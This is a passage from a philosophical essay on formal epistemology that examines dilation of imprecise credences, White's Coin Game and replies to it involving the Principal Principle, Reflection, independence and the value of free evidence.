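The exemption may apply too widely. "Francis is brown" looks as simple as "Speedy won", but a goat farmer presumably knows that goats come in several colours and that a brown goat isn't a white one. If knowing that one of six horses wins is evidence about Speedy, knowing the possible colours seems to be evidence about Francis, and then Condition 2 doesn't apply to the goats either. Landes and colleagues say that the language a person uses at the time settles which claims are atomic, and they accept that people with different languages may end up with different credences. But it's odd for your credence about a goat to depend on whether your language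 has a basic word for brown.

Landes and colleagues note that the premise Hart and Titelbaum attack in White's paper is only similar to Condition 2. White does not restrict the logical form of p, and heads dilates in the same way whether or not p is atomic. White might still be able to use the same exemption, because one bad case is enough for his objection to ranges. He could choose an atomic p on which Mark has no evidence and then say that the race is irrelevant.

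This would help White less than it seems to. The feeling that a match is uninformative is just as strong for Speedy as for Mark's p, and people who have it don't first check whether the claim is atomic. If the feeling is wrong about Speedy, White needs some other reason to trust it about p. The restricted premise also requires any precise credence in p to be 1/2. Someone who thinks Mark's credence in p should be a range has no reason to grant that.

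### Keeping the intuition by giving up conditionalization

Wallmann and Williamson (2020), in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, take a more radical approach. Suppose you know that the chance of rain tomorrow in a Welsh village is 0.7, and on much weaker evidence you have credence 0.3 that Fred's cancer will recur. You then learn that it will rain if and only if Fred's cancer recurs. Conditionalization sets both credences to exactly 0.5, ignoring the difference in evidence. Wallmann and Williamson think you must at least be allowed to keep a credence above 0.5 in rain, because a known chance is better evidence than what you have about Fred.

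Discussing Hart and Titelbaum's point, they say that even if biconditionals are puzzling, you still have to believe something when you learn one, and it's more counterintuitive to give weak evidence as much weight as a chance. They accept that conditionalization gives 0.5, so they reject it as a universal rule. Williamson's alternative is to choose new credences that fit the total evidence and are otherwise as even as possible, which allows the credence in rain to stay at 0.7.

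This policy accounts for how good the evidence behind each credence is, which the standard formula leaves out. But if rain stays at 0.7 when you learn that both or neither will happen, your credence in Fred's recurrence has to jump from 0.3 to 0.7 because of a weather forecast. If you learned instead that exactly one of the two would happen, the policy would keep rain at 0.7 and the recurrence at 0.3. So finding out whether they match could raise your credence that Fred's cancer will recur but could never lower it. You could foresee this, and it would be strange not to raise your credence already. With conditionalization, the recurrence goes to 0.5 if they match and about 0.16 if they don't, and these average to 0.3 when weighted by how likely each answer is.

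White can't easily take this approach. The calculation that makes the credence in heads dilate applies conditionalization to every member of the representor, so if the rule fails for biconditionals, defenders of imprecise credences can refuse to apply it in that calculation too.

### Does the Principal Principle imply anything of the kind?

Richard Pettigrew also objected, in a blog post and a 2020 paper both titled *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*. On Pettigrew's account, evidence is admissible for A only if it is independent of A under every chance function you consider possible. "A if and only if F" fails this test even when you know nothing about F, so Condition 2 is false. Landes and colleagues reply that the test is far too strict, because learning even tomorrow's tide times could then entitle you to ignore the known chance of a coin landing heads.

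Others deny that the argument has much to do with chance. Gyenis and Wroński (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, point out that the proof derives a conclusion about independence from assumptions about independence, and that Condition 2 isn't a theorem of probability theory. Landes and colleagues answer that the Principal Principle and the two conditions justify those assumptions.

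Even the conclusion is weaker than the original paper's title suggests. Gallow (2020) notes in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible* that a credence of 1/2 in every atomic claim is not enough to satisfy the full Principle of Indifference, which spreads credence evenly over all the possibilities. Gallow argues that the full principle conflicts with the Principal Principle. Suppose your language has just two atomic claims, A and "the chance of A is 1/3". Full indifference gives each of the four combinations 1/4, so your credence in A given that the chance is 1/3 is 1/2, but the Principal Principle requires it to be 1/3.

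The most recent paper in the dispute, *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited* (Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro 2025), gives a small counterexample. There are three possible worlds, with credences 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. In the first two worlds, the chance of the first is 1/3 and the chance of the second is 2/3. In the third world, the chance of the third is 1. Given the first set of chances, your credence in the first world is 1/7 divided by 3/7, which is 1/3, as the Principal Principle requires. The other credences fit the chances in the same way. But your credence in any claim about these worlds is a whole number of sevenths, so it is never 1/2.

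Wroński and colleagues also complain that Hawthorne and colleagues never explain what they mean by "atomic". Formal epistemologists often treat propositions as sets of possible worlds, and it isn't clear which of those sets would count as atomic. Wroński and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could take their example to refute Condition 2 instead of the whole argument. But without Condition 2, the Principal Principle still wouldn't yield the credence of 1/2.

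## What the reply leaves standing: Reflection, independence and the value of information

White's other argument is that dilation conflicts with van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern are more sympathetic to this argument than to his complaint that the label is irrelevant to the coin. They pass over that complaint because they think that Hart and Titelbaum, and Joyce, have answered it.

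### Why wait for the toss?

In van Fraassen's version of Reflection, your credence in A, on the supposition that your later credence in A will be r, must be r. So if you are certain that tomorrow you'll have credence 0.7 in rain, you should have that credence today. The principle has known exceptions. For example, if you expect to be drunk tonight and confident that you can drive, you shouldn't share that confidence now. But as Topey points out, Mark isn't in that position, because he expects to lose no information and to respond rationally to what he sees.

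Before the toss, Mark knows that his credence in heads will have the wide range however the coin lands. By Reflection, it should have that range already. But Mark knows the coin is fair, so his credence in heads must be 1/2. White concludes that Mark's credence in p can't be imprecise.

The argument extends Reflection from single numbers to ranges, and Joyce thinks it fails at that step. Joyce, whom Topey quotes, holds that Mark's two possible later states are complementary, and that there is "no single belief state for heads that you will inhabit whatever you learn". In the two-member example, the credence in heads ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 whichever side shows, but the member at the bottom of the range after one result is at the top after the other.

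Topey asks why it should matter which member has which number. The members are only probability functions, with no identity beyond the numbers they assign. For Mark, the difference is that in one case he is certain that p matches heads and in the other that it matches tails. People with precise credences can also end up in different overall states depending on what they learn, and Reflection still applies to them. If any difference blocked Reflection, you could use it only when you knew everything you were going to believe.

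Topey's example is the Birthday Predicament. Mark drank too much at his party and can't remember who came. His credence is 0.3 for Amanda and 0.7 each for Becky and Carl. Jill, who remembers everything, says that tomorrow she will tell him either that Amanda was there if and only if Becky was, or that Amanda was there if and only if Carl was. Either statement would raise his credence that Amanda came to 0.5 (the odds are 3/7 × 7/3 = 1). The two possible later states differ, since one links Amanda to Becky and the other to Carl. Yet Topey thinks it's clear that Mark should raise his credence to 0.5 now.

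The numbers are not quite right. Jill's promise already gives Mark information, because it rules out the cases where Amanda differs from both of the others. If Mark treats the three guests as independent, and Jill picks at random when both statements are true, the promise alone should raise his credence in Amanda to about 0.43, and it should stay there whichever statement she makes. (He would get 0.5 only by ignoring how Jill chose what to say, which is the usual mistake in the Monty Hall problem.) But the corrected case still supports Topey's point. Mark will end up in one of two different states, his credence in Amanda will be the same in both, and he should have that credence today.

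Joyce seems to be right that the reasoning behind Reflection for single numbers doesn't support it for ranges. Mark should have 0.43 today because a precise person's possible later credences average to her present one, as they did in the race. Each member's later credences in heads also average to its present one, 0.5, so this reasoning doesn't give Mark a range of 0.2 to 0.8 now. We can say this without giving the members identities. Before the toss, each member already has a credence in heads given either result, so the pairing of 0.2 with 0.8 is already part of what Mark believes.

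Topey has a second argument. Suppose Mark's attitude to heads depends on which side shows. It then matches his attitude to p if "p" shows and his attitude to not-p if "not p" shows. The toss changes neither of those attitudes, so they must have differed from the start. But Mark had the same evidence for p as for not-p, namely none.

A defender of ranges can accept that they differed, if this means only that Mark was not exactly as confident of p as of its negation. Eva and Stern distinguish judging two claims equally likely from having no view about which is more likely, and Mark has no view. Topey worries that, by this standard, you could have the same imprecise credence in two claims only if you were certain that they matched. This seems mistaken. Suppose someone will toss one mystery coin twice. Every probability function in your representor can assign the same probability to heads on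 the first toss as to heads on the second, even though you aren't certain that the tosses will match.

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) turns Joyce's answer into a principle called Identity Reflection. It requires that, on the supposition that your later representor will be M, your representor should be M. White's argument relies on what Molinari calls Value Reflection, which requires you to match the range you expect to have, rather than the whole representor. Anyone who conditionalizes every member of their representor, as Mark does, satisfies Identity Reflection.

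This achieves less than it seems to. In the Coin Game, supposing that your later representor will be M amounts to supposing that you'll see the side that leads to M, so the principle requires little more than conditionalizing. It doesn't help someone who finds it odd that Mark can know exactly how wide his range for heads will be and still not adopt that range now.

### What independence rules out

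Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems explain when dilation can happen. A partition can't dilate A if A is independent of each cell under every member of the representor, because then no member's credence in A changes and the range stays the same. When a partition does dilate A, the result is evidence against A under any member that ends up at the bottom of the new range, and evidence for A under any member that ends up at the top.

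To apply this to the Coin Game, we can measure dependence with a ratio that Pedersen and Wheeler use. Divide the credence that two claims are both true by the product of the separate credences. A ratio of 1 means that the claims are independent, a higher one that each supports the other, and a lower one that each counts against the other. For a member with credence x in p, the results are:

| Pair of claims | Credence in both | Product of separate credences | Ratio |
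|---|---|---|---|
| heads; p | x/2 | x/2 | 1 |
| p; the "p" side shows | x/2 | x/2 | 1 |
| heads; the "p" side shows | x/2 | 1/4 | 2x |

The first two pairs are independent, but heads and the label are independent only if x = 1/2, when their ratio is 1. Pedersen and Wheeler accuse White and others of equivocating by treating heads and the label as independent because the other pairs are. The most sensational examples of dilation emphasise that certain events are independent, and readers then assume that a different pair is independent too.

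This diagnosis covers more cases than Hart and Titelbaum's. It fits the race, where x is 1/6 and the ratio for heads and a match is 1/3, so the credence in heads falls by that factor, from 1/2 to 1/6. It also fits the two tosses that may depend on each other, where no one learns a biconditional. But it is a weaker reply to White, who proved that the members' credences in heads move and thinks it absurd that Mark's credence should move with them. Pointing out that heads and the label are dependent on the standard model doesn't answer that objection. The race is a stronger challenge to White, because his own principles lead to the surprising answer there.

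The independence results also suggest a less alarming view of dilation. Commenting on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals existing uncertainty and adds none. Mark's credence in heads was precise, but in the two-member example his credence in "heads and p" already ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 before the coin landed.

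Bayesians often point out that people who start with different credences tend to come together as they share more evidence, and Seidenfeld has called dilation the opposite of this. Stewart and Nielsen question that comparison in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, using a related distinction. Opinions merge when the greatest disagreement over any claim shrinks, whereas dilation concerns a single claim. In the Coin Game, the two members start 0.6 apart on p and agree on heads. After the toss they are 0.6 apart on both, so they have a new disagreement about heads, but their greatest disagreement hasn't grown.

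Pedersen and Wheeler also try to rescue part of White's intuition, using the version in which you hear that a fair coin and a mystery coin landed the same way. They point out that irrelevance can be one-way when credences are ranges, so learning F may leave your range for A unchanged even though learning A changes your range for F. You could therefore keep your credence that the fair coin landed heads at 1/2 when you hear that the coins match, even though seeing the fair coin land heads would widen your range for a match.

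But you can't get this result by conditionalizing every member of a single representor. Each member assigns credence 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to a match, so its credence in heads given a match equals its credence in a match given heads. If one of these conditional credences varies across the members, the other must too. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore construct the set of functions differently for the two questions.

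They support the policy with a bet. After each match you guess how the fair coin landed, and you win a euro if you're right and lose one if you're wrong. If you guess by flipping another fair coin, you break even on average, whatever the bias of the mystery coin. But that's true of random guessing on any bet of this kind. A credence of 1/2 normally means you'd take an even bet on either side. If the mystery coin lands heads only 20% of the time, someone who knows this can offer you a one-euro bet on heads after every match, and you'll lose an average of 60 cents each time.

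Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed an exact condition for dilation. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) found cases where it fails, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, Pedersen and Wheeler thank them for their example. The simpler result, that independence for every member prevents dilation, doesn't rely on that condition.

### Paying not to know

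Levi and Seidenfeld originally raised dilation as a problem for a theorem in Good's 1967 paper. Suppose you have to choose between some options and can first learn the result of an experiment for free. If you have precise credences, conditionalize and maximise expected utility, learning the result first never lowers your expected utility, and raises it if the result might lead you to make a better choice.

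Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why. If you learn the evidence before choosing, you can pick the best option for each possible result. On average, those choices are worth at least as much as the single option with the best average across the results, which is what you would choose without the evidence. Evidence is "free" here if learning it doesn't change what the outcomes are worth to you, as learning the ending of a novel you're halfway through would.

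The theorem fails with imprecise credences. Molinari describes a bet in the Coin Game that wins $100 if the coin lands heads and loses $90 if it lands tails. Mark can decide now whether to take the bet, or wait until he has watched the toss and seen the label. Suppose his representor has the usual two members, with credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in p.

- Before the toss, both members value the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 90 = $5.
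- After the toss, whichever side shows, one member values it at 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 90 = −$52 and the other at 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 90 = $62.

Now suppose Mark follows gamma-maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. He would take the bet now but refuse it after seeing the label, since −$52 is worse than nothing. If he can foresee this, looking is worth $0 to him and not looking is worth $5, so he would pay any amount under $5 to avoid seeing the label, even though seeing it is free.

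A precise person with either member's credences would want to look. Someone with credence 0.2 in p would refuse the bet if "p" showed and take it if "not p" showed, expecting $31 on average. Someone with credence 0.8 would do the opposite and also expect $31. But Mark knows he won't follow either policy. Bradley and Steele compare this sort of planning to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the sirens.

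People have drawn this sort of practical conclusion from dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann noticed dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that led to it.

The problem comes partly from the decision rule. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive one, which rejects an option only if there is an alternative that every member rates higher. Under this rule, Mark may either take or refuse the bet once he has seen the label, so he can't predict what he'll do. On a single member's credences, the expected value of looking could then be anything from −$26, if he bets only when those credences count against it, to $31. If he pays $1 not to look, he expects $4, which is inside that range, so he may either pay or look. Bradley and Steele prove that their rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, and they say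 that earlier work shows no rule can do better.

That still allows Mark to pay to avoid unhelpful evidence, which looks foolish. As Bradley and Steele themselves say, a sensible person would just ignore it. Mark's trouble is that he may not stick to his present plan. If he could commit to the bet before looking, seeing the label would do him no harm.

Molinari suggests that people with imprecise credences value evidence in another sense, by deferring to their better-informed selves. On the supposition that you'll later find a bet desirable, meaning that every member will expect to gain from it, you should find it desirable too. Molinari proves that this holds for people who conditionalize every member, as long as no member rules out any possibility. But the principle covers only bets you will later find desirable. It allows Mark to find the bet on heads desirable now while knowing that he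 won't after the toss. He can therefore defer to his informed self in this sense and still pay to avoid becoming better informed.

Hart and Titelbaum's reply doesn't help with any of this, because the same problem arises without a biconditional. If we offered the same bet on the first of two tosses that may depend on each other, someone who follows gamma-maximin would pay not to hear how the second one landed.

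### Could we keep ranges and avoid dilation?

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider avoiding the problem either by allowing only representors that don't dilate or by changing the rule for updating them.

It is hard to avoid dilation by restricting representors, because almost any imprecise range can produce it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if your credence in a claim is imprecise, and every probability your representor gives it is strictly between 0 and 1, adding independent coin tosses can always produce dilation. For example, a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for a claim E doesn't make heads dilate in the Coin Game. But if a second, independent coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, your range for "E is true and the second coin landed heads" is 0.42 to 0.63. If Jack writes this longer claim on the painted coin instead of p, your credence in heads on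 the painted coin will go from 0.5 to a range of either 0.42–0.63 or 0.37–0.58.

This also undermines Sturgeon's fallback of making Mark's credence in p precise and allowing ranges elsewhere, which Topey mentions as an alternative to rejecting Reflection. If we allow those ranges, dilation will recur in cases that use a couple of coins.

Changing the updating rule also causes problems. Henry Kyburg's theory always uses the most precise estimate available, which prevents dilation but, as Pedersen and Wheeler note, conflicts with conditionalization. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares the standard rule with Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, and finds that the latter two can contradict each other about whether a range should widen or narrow. But under the standard rule, someone who starts with no prior information can't learn anything, however strong the data.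 Bradley and Steele don't think dilation is a good reason to abandon the standard rule.

Even giving up numbers doesn't help. Eva and Stern consider people who only compare claims, judging one to be at least as likely as another. Suppose you have a fair coin and a second coin that is black on one side and grey on the other, and you know nothing else about the second coin. You judge heads and tails equally likely, but have no view about how likely black is compared with grey. You then learn that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black. Heads must now be as likely as black, and tails as likely as grey, so if you still have no view about black and grey, you can't have one about heads and tails. The same happens if you instead learn that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed grey.

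So you lose an opinion about a fair coin whatever you learn, even though you never had a range of credences for anything. Eva and Stern derive this result from weak rules for comparing claims and for updating the comparisons. To avoid it, you would have to reject one of those rules, stop treating heads and tails as equally likely when you know the coin is fair, or follow White and treat complete ignorance about black and grey as equal confidence in them.
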